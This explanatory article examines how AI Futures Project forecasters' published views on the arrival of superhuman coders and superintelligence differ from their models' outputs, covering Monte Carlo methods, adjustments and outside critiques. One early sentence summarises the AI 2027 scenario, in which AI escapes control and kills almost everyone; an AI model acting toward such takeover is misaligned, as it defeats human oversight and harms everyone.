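# Separating a forecasting model's output from the forecasters' all-things-considered views

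## How does a model's output differ from a forecaster's overall view?

A quantitative model of when an event will happen outputs a date, or a probability distribution over dates, for a given set of parameter values. The forecaster's all-things-considered forecast also takes into account the chance that the model is wrong and any relevant considerations the model leaves out. The change from the model's output to this forecast is called the forecaster's adjustment. Several people who forecast the arrival of advanced AI now publish both the output and the overall forecast.

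In April 2025, Eli Lifland's overall forecast of when an AI company would first build a "superhuman coder" was later than the forecasts from his two models. With his parameter values, the models gave median dates of 2027 and 2028, while his own median was 2030. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) lists all three dates in one table and explains that his own median also takes account of influences such as geopolitics and macroeconomics.

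The models accompanied *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in which AI systems come close to automating all coding in early 2027, then speed up their own improvement and far surpass humans within about a year. In one ending, the AI kills almost everyone in 2030; in the other, the leading company slows down and keeps control. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. He and Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, a small research group funded by donations and grants.

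The year in the title of *AI 2027* was chosen before the models were built. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when drafting began in early 2024, and it had moved to 2028 by publication. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". Lifland similarly said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the timelines forecast was mainly meant to explain the team's reasoning, and that moving the whole story by a year would have taken too much work.

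Forecast dates are hard to interpret without exact definitions of the milestones. A superhuman coder (SC) can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 copies of the SC for each of its human research engineers, and each copy would finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Since December 2025 the AI Futures Project has forecast the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace the company's whole coding staff. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) makes the human researchers obsolete too. A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, and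 superintelligence far surpasses the best humans across the same range. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating coding or AI research to superintelligence.

### From parameters to a date

The simpler of Lifland's two models, which he and Jurkovic named time-horizon-extension, extrapolates the time horizons of AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had measured a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years on an extension of the same tests, and that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months.

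At 2,000 working hours to the year, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes a little over 16 doublings, or about six years from March 2025. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes about three years. The model then adds four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better systems in-house than they have released. It also shortens the total time because AI will speed up AI research along the way.

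These numbers are uncertain, so most of them get a range. Lifland's 80% interval for the doubling time ran from 2.5 to 9 months, and for the required horizon from one month to 1,200 years. He put 45% on steady exponential growth, 45% on faster-than-exponential growth and 10% on slower-than-exponential growth. In the Monte Carlo method, a computer draws a random value for each parameter, calculates when the milestone is reached, and repeats the process many times. The resulting dates form the model's distribution. Lifland used 5,000 runs when he compared versions of his models in May 2025. If 2,000 of 5,000 runs reach the milestone by the end of 2027, the model's probability of reaching it by then is 40%.

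People may summarise such a distribution by its median, the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone, or by its mode, the year in which the most runs reach it. Timelines distributions tend to have an early peak and a long tail because progress can be slower than expected for decades, so the mode usually comes before the median. The first version of the time-horizon-extension model had its median in August 2027 and its mode in 2026. The other model, benchmarks-and-gaps, had its median in December 2028 and its mode in 2027.

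A median-parameter run is a single run with every parameter set to its median. Its date can differ from the median date of the random runs. For example, if a model adds up two stages, each equally likely to last 1, 3 or 20 months, the total is 6 months when both stages are at their median. But five of the nine equally likely combinations last 21 months or more, and the median of the runs is 21 months. The AI Futures Project's models also include a choice between growth curves, which has no median. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that time-horizon-extension, with its parameters at their medians, gives January 2027 if growth accelerates and September 2028 if it is exponential. The median of the random runs lies between these dates.

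After the AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025, *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others compared the group's old modal year with the new model's median-parameter date and reported the difference as a delay, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The forecasts had moved later, but part of the reported delay came from comparing two different statistics. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

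### Where judgement enters

The forecaster's judgement has already shaped the 2028 figure twice. Comparing it with 2030 hides this, because 2028 looks like calculation and only the difference looks like opinion.

Forecasters' judgment shapes a model's structure, including its inputs and the equations that connect them. The 2025 models counted only researchers' labour as an input to better software. Their successor also counts the computing power that experiments need, and that change alone moved the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder about a year later. The shape of the growth curve matters more. When Kokotajlo replaced accelerating growth with a plain exponential in the new model and kept everything else fixed, his date for the Automated Coder moved by five years, to 2034.

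Forecasters' judgment also enters a model through its parameter values. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its values rest on data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses". Lifland thought a superhuman coder needed a ten-year horizon, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks was enough. The benchmarks-and-gaps model estimates how long AI will take to get from a high score on a research-engineering test to real work at an AI company. Its median was 2028 with Lifland's values, 2027 with Jurkovic's, and 2032 with values from three professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch.

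Forecasters can build their doubts about a model into its parameters. Lifland's version of benchmarks-and-gaps includes 5.5 months for "unknown unknowns". The group's August 2026 forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), partly extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and entered a median growth rate of five to seven times a year. Another forecaster with the same beliefs might have entered ten and corrected the answer afterwards, which would have made the published gap between model and forecaster wider.

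Comparing a model's output with the forecaster's overall view shows only the judgement used to adjust the output. A small gap may mean that the forecaster trusts the model, or that he picked values that lead to a date he already believed. The August 2026 update acknowledges that its forecasters could have done the latter without noticing, though they tried to choose their values before looking at the results.

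### A formula for doubting a model

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out what a reader should do with a calculated probability when the calculation might be wrong. Let X be the event and let A be the statement that the argument behind the calculation is sound. The calculation can only supply P(X|A), the probability of the event if the argument is sound. The quantity that matters is

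P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Ord and his co-authors were thinking of catastrophes. Suppose a report puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, and a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed. If it is, the reader would put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand. The formula then gives just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility of a flaw. An argument can fail in its background theory, in the particular model built on that theory, or in the arithmetic, so they split P(A) into three factors, one for each. They require a theory or model only to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question at hand. A timelines model might be adequate for distinguishing this decade from the next but not for distinguishing 2028 from 2030.

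They add that the correction matters mainly for extreme probabilities, and that a moderate estimate might shift only from 10% to 10.001%. That example assumes a tiny chance that the model is wrong. Nobody is 99.9% sure that a model of AI progress is sound, and with doubts of 30% or 40%, a moderate probability can shift a lot. Almost any second opinion on a one-in-a-billion estimate will be higher, but a second opinion on a 50% estimate could be higher or lower, and the formula doesn't determine which. The forecaster has to supply P(X|not A), the probability of the event if the model is unsound, usually from another method or from a general sense of how such things go.

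Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of some milestone by the end of 2027. The forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the model is sound, and uses a forecast of slower progress if it is not.

| | Weight | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.6 | 50% | 80% |
| Alternative view | 0.4 | 10% | 40% |
| Mixture | | 34% | 64% |

The first entry in the bottom row is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, and the second is calculated the same way. If the probability rises in a straight line between the two dates, it reaches 50% in about August 2029, which is the forecaster's all-things-considered median.

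If the alternative view does not reach 50% until the end of 2050, averaging the two medians with the same weights gives a date around the end of 2036, about seven years after the true median of August 2029. By the end of 2036, the mixture's probability is already above 64%. The error comes from averaging dates instead of probabilities, which the formula averages. If the alternative view's median moves to 2100 but its figures for 2027 and 2030 stay the same, the true median remains in August 2029, while the average of the medians moves to the 2050s.

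The formula can also be used in reverse to check how much weight a forecaster could be giving a model. In 2023 researchers at Epoch, an institute that studies trends in AI, released a model of when transformative AI would arrive. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the model gives a 53% chance by 2070 when its inputs come from superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters had given a 3.75% chance when asked directly. With those two figures, the most weight they could have given the model is 7%, and that assumes they saw no chance of transformative AI by 2070 if the model was unsound. Perhaps they would have rejected the model, or perhaps they had never worked out what their views on its inputs implied, in which case one of the two sets of answers needs revising.

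In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, each author weights three ways of estimating how capable an Automated Coder must be: from time horizons, from revenue, and from how much AI speeds up programmers. The rest of the model is the same for all three, so the resulting mixture covers only uncertainty about that estimate. The authors still have to adjust the model's output for any doubts about the shared part.

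### Independent impressions and conditional forecasts

EA Forum's *Independent impression* defines an independent impression as a belief that a person forms without deferring to what others believe. It may draw on other people's arguments, but not on the mere fact that they hold their views. An all-things-considered belief does allow for deference. The idea of an independent impression goes back to a discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias, where Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested the name. The usual reason for keeping such impressions separate is to stop a group from counting one person's opinion many times.

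A model's output is different from the forecaster's independent impression. When Lifland distrusts his model because it may be missing something, that distrust is part of his independent impression, since it is his own judgment, but the model's output doesn't include it. The output can also reflect deference to other people. For the August 2026 update, Kokotajlo had to estimate how fast the speed-up of programmers was growing. The evidence he cited pointed to a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but he entered five months, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, thought the growth was slower.

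A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event assuming something else holds. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of being reached by the end of 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development, and a 10% chance if somebody does. If the forecaster puts the chance of a slowdown at 25%, the unconditional probability is 47.5%. The calculation has the same form as the one for model doubt, but here the uncertainty is about what governments and companies will do, and even a perfect model of the technology would not reduce it.

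An all-things-considered forecast can still be conditional, and readers easily miss the condition. The April 2025 page assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown, but its all-things-considered row also took in geopolitics, so it is unclear whether Lifland's 2030 forecast allowed for a slowdown. In its August 2026 update, the group admitted that it had not been clear about this and that some members had been assuming the opposite of what their documentation implied. Since then, they have forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, posted in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and urged the industry to pause. If the industry paused and no such system appeared in 2027, their forecast would not have failed, because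 its condition would not have been met.

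## How and why did the AI 2027 authors depart from their models?

### The April 2025 forecasts

In April 2025, every forecaster who used the two models gave a later date for the superhuman coder than the models did. The table gives the medians and 80% intervals that Lifland and Jurkovic published. The FutureSearch column combines the answers of three forecasters, who used only one of the models.

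| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon-extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All-things-considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland's median of 2030 and Jurkovic's of 2028 could not have come from weighting their two models, because the median of a mixture always lies between the medians of its parts. Something outside the models moved both forecasts later. The early ends of their intervals also moved later by a year, so the forecasters did more than widen their ranges to allow for error.

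Lifland explained his adjustment in January 2026, in the AI Futures Project's post on how its forecasts had changed. He gave some weight to the possibility that the models used a poor framework or left out important factors. He also gave weight to other heuristics and alternative models, which overall suggested later dates. In the formula of Ord and his co-authors, the first reason lowers P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, and the second helps determine what to expect if it is not.

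The two or three years between Lifland's forecast and the models may also be what was left of his older view, which put AGI much later. His median for AGI, which he equates with TED-AI, was 2038 in January 2024 and 2035 by the middle of that year. It fell to 2032 in December, after early versions of the timelines model gave earlier dates than he had expected. By April 2025 it was 2031, a year later than his median for the superhuman coder.

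Kokotajlo, who has no column in the table, had a median of 2028 for AGI, the year in which Jurkovic expected only the superhuman coder. His median had been 2027 until February 2025, and he said he changed it mainly because the benchmarks-and-gaps argument convinced him. He added that it probably did so because events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, had already shaped his intuitions. The benchmarks-and-gaps work had moved Lifland's forecast earlier.

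### Later coding, faster takeoff

Corrections in May 2025 moved the medians of Lifland's two models to 2029 and 2030, and in December the group replaced both with the AI Futures Model. The new model covers both the arrival of the Automated Coder and takeoff, and Lifland adjusted its results for the two in opposite directions.

With Lifland's parameters, the model's median for the AC was late 2030. He put his own median at mid 2032, and the AI Futures Project's announcement gives two main reasons. The first was the chance of unknown limitations and mistakes. He had moved his 2025 forecast later for the same reason and was glad he had, but he wanted a smaller adjustment this time because the group had tested the new model much more thoroughly. The second was that the model assumes progress in training data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland guessed that modelling data separately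 would make timelines a bit longer, at least if AI companies cannot fully rely on synthetic (AI-generated) data.

Lifland's total adjustment in December 2025 was about a year and a half, which doesn't look any smaller than his earlier one, at least compared with the benchmarks-and-gaps model. That model's median was December 2028 and his own was 2030, about a year and a half later if "2030" means the middle of the year, as it does in the group's records. Perhaps the allowance for unknown mistakes did shrink and the data problem made up the difference, but the announcement doesn't give separate figures for the two. He also moved his 90th percentile for coding automation from 2062 to 2085.

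For takeoff, Lifland raised the model's 26% chance of getting from the AC to superintelligence within a year to 30%, and its 43% chance within three years to 60%. The second change is much bigger because of what the model leaves out. The model's fastest takeoffs usually depend on research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. If better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last, AI can improve itself very quickly without extra computing power. With Lifland's median parameters, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before, so something else would have to speed up progress for takeoff to be fast.

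That help could come from AI that designs and makes computer hardware, or from automation of the wider economy, and the model includes neither. Both have longer lead times than software research. Lifland thought a year might be enough for them to make a substantial difference, but they mainly affected his view of the slower takeoffs, where he now thought superintelligence could still arrive within three years. He also expected companies with vast amounts of AI labour to switch to research that needs less computing power. He thought unknown mistakes probably make the model's takeoff too fast, just as they make its AC date too early, but that for takeoff the known omissions mattered more.

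These adjustments explain why, in January 2026, Lifland's median for the AC was about 1.5 years later than the model's, while his median for TED-AI, January 2035, was 1.5 years earlier than the model's. He expected a much shorter interval between the two milestones, with medians only about two and a half years apart, compared with about five and a half years in the model.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median for the AC, which was late 2029 with his parameters, but widened the distribution on both sides. He gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

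His median stayed the same because several considerations roughly cancelled out. He felt intuitively that the AC could not be more than five years away. He thought the intuition was probably wrong where it clashed with the model, but gave it some weight because it had served him well in earlier forecasts. General caution pushed his estimate later, as did the possibility that AI companies had sped up progress since 2024 by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks, and could not keep expanding it at that pace.

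Kokotajlo also had private information that pointed to somewhat shorter timelines. He planned to revisit it within a few months, when he would know more, and expected to move his forecast earlier then. Strictly speaking, a forecaster who expects his next revision to go in a particular direction should make some of it straight away. His median did move earlier in April 2026, though the group's published reasons were mainly new measurements and new AI models.

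Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and like Lifland, he shifted probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He also questioned the correlation in the model's runs between early automation of coding and fast takeoff. He suggested that if automation comes late, companies will have accumulated so much computing power by then that takeoff could be extremely fast.

### More judgement inside the model

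In the update for the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. According to the AI Futures Project, AI systems had improved at coding faster than the two had expected. Both had estimated that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months; Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was as much a judgement call as anything he did in December, but he entered it as a parameter, so it created no gap between the model's output and his forecast.

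In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters' favourite new method for predicting the AC uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an AC at 20, so uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months at his doubling time of five months, and the update accordingly gives May 2028 for this method. The full model also allows for faster doublings as automation advances and for changes in computing power and staff.

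Kokotajlo accepted the model's weighted mixture of the uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods almost unchanged as his AC forecast. He moved the median one month earlier, to November 2027, because of a separate check on how closely events were following the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what happened. In February they estimated progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July their preliminary figure was about 75%. The scenario reaches full coding automation at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after its publication. At 60% of that pace, the AC would arrive in early 2028. At 75%, it would take 2.33 years and arrive in mid 2027, several months before the model's median. Kokotajlo moved his forecast only a small part of the way towards that earlier date.

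He also became slightly more confident than the model's output implied, because all three methods gave similar dates even though he had chosen their parameters without calculating the results. This agreement is some evidence, but less than three separate models would provide, because he guessed the parameters for all three methods and a mistake in the part of the model they share could make all three dates wrong.

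In December, Kokotajlo was nervous about relying so heavily on time horizons. He wrote that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if the data existed, and he gave some weight to revenue growth as well. He could account for these considerations only in his all-things-considered forecast, which he made wider than the model's distribution. By August the model included both trends, and he made his forecast slightly narrower than its distribution. He was still weighing different kinds of evidence, but he now did much of that weighing inside the model instead of after seeing its output, so a one-month adjustment to the output doesn't reflect it.

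Lifland again adjusted his forecast toward a later Automated Coder (AC), for the same two reasons as in December, and toward a faster takeoff. Brendan Halstead, the update's third author, published his first forecast. The table shows the dates by which each of them gave a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an AC, after all adjustments.

| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
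| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They largely agreed about how soon the AC might arrive. Their 10% dates are only five months apart, while their 90% dates are spread over 40 years, so they disagreed mostly about how long it could take if progress is slower than expected.

### Halstead's changes to the runs

With Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of the AC arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. The second cut nearly doubles the chance that the AC arrives after 2034.

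Halstead had some reasons to expect an earlier date. The AI Futures Project's update cites preliminary results from another group, P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If AI is already that good at choosing experiments, human-level coding may also be nearer than the model implies. Halstead also expected AI companies to invest more than the model assumed. But he thought that AI's alignment and its reasoning about what is true might improve more slowly than its technical skill and become the bottleneck. He also allowed for unknown unknowns, which he thought should make the median later.

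His takeoff adjustment was more elaborate and changed the model's individual runs. The model leaves out the automation of hardware research, and he thought this automation would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. For each run, he therefore drew a maximum takeoff length at random from four equally likely options: two years, five years, ten years or no limit. If the run took longer than that to get from the AC to TED-AI, he shortened its takeoff to the limit. An eight-year takeoff, for example, had a one in four chance of being cut to two years, a one in four chance of being cut to five, and an even chance of staying at eight.

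Halstead also worried that the model's shortest takeoffs were too short, because real AI research has more sequential steps than a mathematical model includes. The group had recently found one such step, retraining AI systems with new algorithms. He gave each run a 25% chance of having a minimum takeoff length of six months, so a two-month takeoff would become six months in a quarter of cases.

Finally, he reweighted the runs to match his own forecast for the AC. The simplified calculation below uses only his two published changes and rounds "nearly 90%" to 90%.

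| Arrival of the AC | Share of the model's runs | Halstead's probability | Weight for each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| 2030 to 2034 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 2035 or later | 10% | 20% | 2 |

Each weight is Halstead's probability divided by the share of runs. A run in which the AC arrives in 2040 gets double weight in the takeoff forecast as well as the arrival forecast. In the model, earlier arrival tends to go with faster takeoff. In the December version with Lifland's parameters, research speed-ups accelerated at least as sharply as in the group's 2025 takeoff model in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs that reached the superhuman coder in 2027. Giving late runs more weight therefore also makes slow takeoffs more likely. Halstead's method keeps the link between arrival date and takeoff speed, a link Kokotajlo had doubted in December.

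### Changing what the forecasts are about

Some of the early adjustments may have had nothing to do with the quality of the models. The all-things-considered row on the April 2025 page included geopolitics, but the page ruled out a slowdown, catastrophes such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and significant disruption to supply chains. That left little for geopolitics to change, though it might have covered milder export controls or government funding for AI companies. If the forecasters did allow for a slowdown despite ruling it out, part of the gap between Lifland's models and his 2030 median was a prediction about governments.

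In its August 2026 update, the group removed the ambiguity by making all its forecasts conditional on the fastest technically feasible progress. They considered this more informative than accounting for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. They also edited their supplementary materials, which had implied that they were adjusting for slowdowns with non-technical causes.

The change makes it harder to compare the authors' adjustments over time, because a forecaster who stops allowing for government intervention will give an earlier date even if he has learned nothing new about AI. It also narrows the term "all-things-considered", which since August 2026 has meant the authors' overall view of what is technically possible, excluding how likely they think a pause is.

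### The November 2026 forecast

In its newest forecast, dated 10 November 2026, the group expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Its authors also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. In August, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's parameters.

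The authors responded by filtering the model's runs, keeping the existing parameter ranges but discarding every run that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026 moves the date later, because such runs have slower growth. Filtering is a useful way to bring new evidence into a model, but here it relies on runs that were very unlikely under the model a few months earlier, and it cannot correct a mistake in the equations that all the runs share. The authors looked for reasons why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

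The authors also used several simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation includes parameter uncertainty. Extending the productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. Their overall forecast of "2027" is later than the filtered model's median and earlier than the staff-based estimate, so they still had to decide how much to trust each method.

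Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that its models' scores on a combined set of tests were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The public version of METR's report includes the curve behind that figure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for judging the main conclusions, saying it could help other developers speed up their research. The 80% share, and therefore the figure of 1.7, has much less public support.

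METR also recalculated the rise in scores under different assumptions about how hard the tests were, and got rates between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier one. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed in every case, the AI-driven pace would be between about 1.1 and 2.5 times the historical rate. At the low end, the authors would have had little reason to change their August forecasts in response to the METR report.

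## What did critics find, and does it affect the authors' own forecasts?

The models published with *AI 2027* contained mistakes that made their dates too early, and readers outside the team found the biggest ones. The longest critique was *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. Titotal reviewed the code as well as the write-up and objected mainly to the shape of the growth curve.

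### A curve that reaches infinity on schedule

In the accelerating version of time-horizon-extension, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

As n grows, this approaches a limit of 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. Counting from March 2025, infinitely many doublings would therefore be complete by December 2028. The formula breaks down after that date. When titotal used it to calculate the time horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number. The 45-month limit depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction per doubling, so changing the starting horizon or the horizon required for a superhuman coder doesn't affect it.

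Without counting AI's help with research, the curve takes 37 months to go from a horizon of 15 minutes to one of ten working years. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, adds 36 doublings but only eight months. With steady exponential growth, those doublings would take more than 13 years.

A Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting value of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035. The median could move that far because more than half of the runs use exponential or slower growth. Arrival dates barely changed in the accelerating runs, which are the main source of the model's early dates.

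In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that this test had exposed a fault. The altered model gave a 5.8% chance of a superhuman coder in 2025 even when AI could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks, which nobody would forecast. But he thought the fault had no effect on the published forecast, because the authors had estimated the chance of acceleration for AI at its 2025 level and started every run there.

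The AI Futures Project made a related argument in its December 2025 *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. If doublings get easier as AI gets more capable, anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. If the published curve is extended backwards, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. The Reddit test instead combined that horizon with the 2025 doubling time.

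This is a good answer to the test, but it doesn't remove the 45-month limit, which comes from two judgement calls. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months as a compromise between measured trends that ranged from 2.5 to 7 months, and they chose 10% without a measurement to support it. The curve would take 51 months to reach ten working years with 5%, and 28 months with 15%.

Titotal thought it "crazy" that the original model used exactly 10% in every accelerating run. The fixed figure made the models overconfident about an important number. But when Lifland gave it a range in May 2025, each model's median moved by only one month, according to the appendix to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast.

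Titotal also found the case for accelerating growth weak. The authors had argued in part that companies were releasing new models sooner after training them. Titotal pointed out that this would make progress look faster than it was, and the authors withdrew the argument. In the December response, Lifland relied on two other arguments. First, an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by METR's human-based measure, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. Second, long tasks mostly demand the same few skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two. He now thought the 45% probability of acceleration had been too low.

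Those arguments support acceleration at some point, but the forecast also depends on when it starts. Lifland tried to estimate how much easier each doubling is than the last before checking what his answers implied for the model. He got about 7% when comparing hours with weeks and 30% when comparing weeks with years. His intuition was that substantial acceleration begins at horizons of weeks to months, far above the 15 minutes at which the original curve started to bend.

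### Six curves through the same data

METR's chart had only eleven data points. Titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to them and could hardly tell the fits apart. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, but endorsed none of them. The table shows when each reaches the horizon that Jurkovic or Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need.

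| Story | Jurkovic's requirement | Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The published accelerating curve, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024 and 2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
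| Progress levels off at ten hours | never | never |

Mid-2026 has passed without a superhuman coder, so the first curve was too steep. The dates from the other curves differ by years, and the eleven data points could not have ruled out any of those curves in 2025. The two forecasters' requirements differ by a factor of more than 80, which shifts the date by four years on METR's curve but not at all on the steepest one.

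The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fit on the group's own blog. The group's model already mixed accelerating, steady and slowing growth, but the forecasters chose the proportions of the mixture and the exact shape of each curve.

### What the corrections changed

Before titotal's critique appeared, a reader named Peter Johnson had suggested or inspired several changes to both models, which Lifland made in May 2025. The time-horizon-extension median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the benchmarks-and-gaps median moved from December 2028 to March 2030.

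The largest change was to account for diminishing returns. In the original models, AI that made research twice as fast also made software improve twice as fast. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview published in August 2026, Lifland gave the extreme example of AI that sped up research a millionfold, which would achieve very little if algorithms were already close to their limit. Accounting for diminishing returns moved the two medians 13 and 8 months later. Some of the other changes moved them slightly earlier.

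Titotal's main contribution was to run the model backwards. With Jurkovic's parameters, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic thought that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. The discrepancy came from a bug in how the model interpolates AI's speedup of research between 2025, when the factor was about 1.1, and the arrival of the superhuman coder, when Lifland expected it to be 8.5. Halfway there, the code used the geometric mean of the two numbers, 3.06.

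A factor of 1 means that AI gives no help, so Lifland meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. The geometric mean of those two values is 0.87, and adding back the 1 gives 1.87. The bug greatly exaggerated AI's help in the years before the superhuman coder. When run backwards in time, the code gave factors below 1, which would mean that early AI tools slowed research down. Fixing this bug alone moves the original time-horizon-extension median about nine months later.

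The fix also improved the accelerating curve's fit to past time horizons. The authors attribute this largely to luck, because they had not checked the fit before publishing. The exponential curve's fit to the earliest points got worse.

The corrections prompted by Johnson and titotal, plus a few small ones the group found itself, move the median of time-horizon-extension from August 2027 to November 2029 and lower the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500. Lifland and Kokotajlo had at first replied that titotal's points would not significantly move their overall median, but Lifland later added that they might.

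The chart that many readers saw was wrong in a different way. It showed past time horizons and a curve rising steeply to 2027 that came from neither model. Lifland had drawn the curve separately, with each doubling 15% easier instead of 10%, and the group later found a bug in that code too. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, the *AI 2027* co-author who writes Astral Codex Ten, had both presented new AI results as support for this curve. The AI Futures Project apologised, but noted that the curve ran higher in 2025 than a typical run of the real model. The same results would have looked like stronger evidence for short timelines if compared with the model.

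### Did the models only restate the authors' beliefs?

Benchmarks-and-gaps starts from RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering. The write-up fits an S-shaped curve to AI systems' scores and concludes that the systems will match the best humans in 2026. Titotal found that the code does not use this curve. Each forecaster had instead entered his own range of dates. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. Both ranges were in the write-up, but a reader could easily have assumed that they came from the curve.

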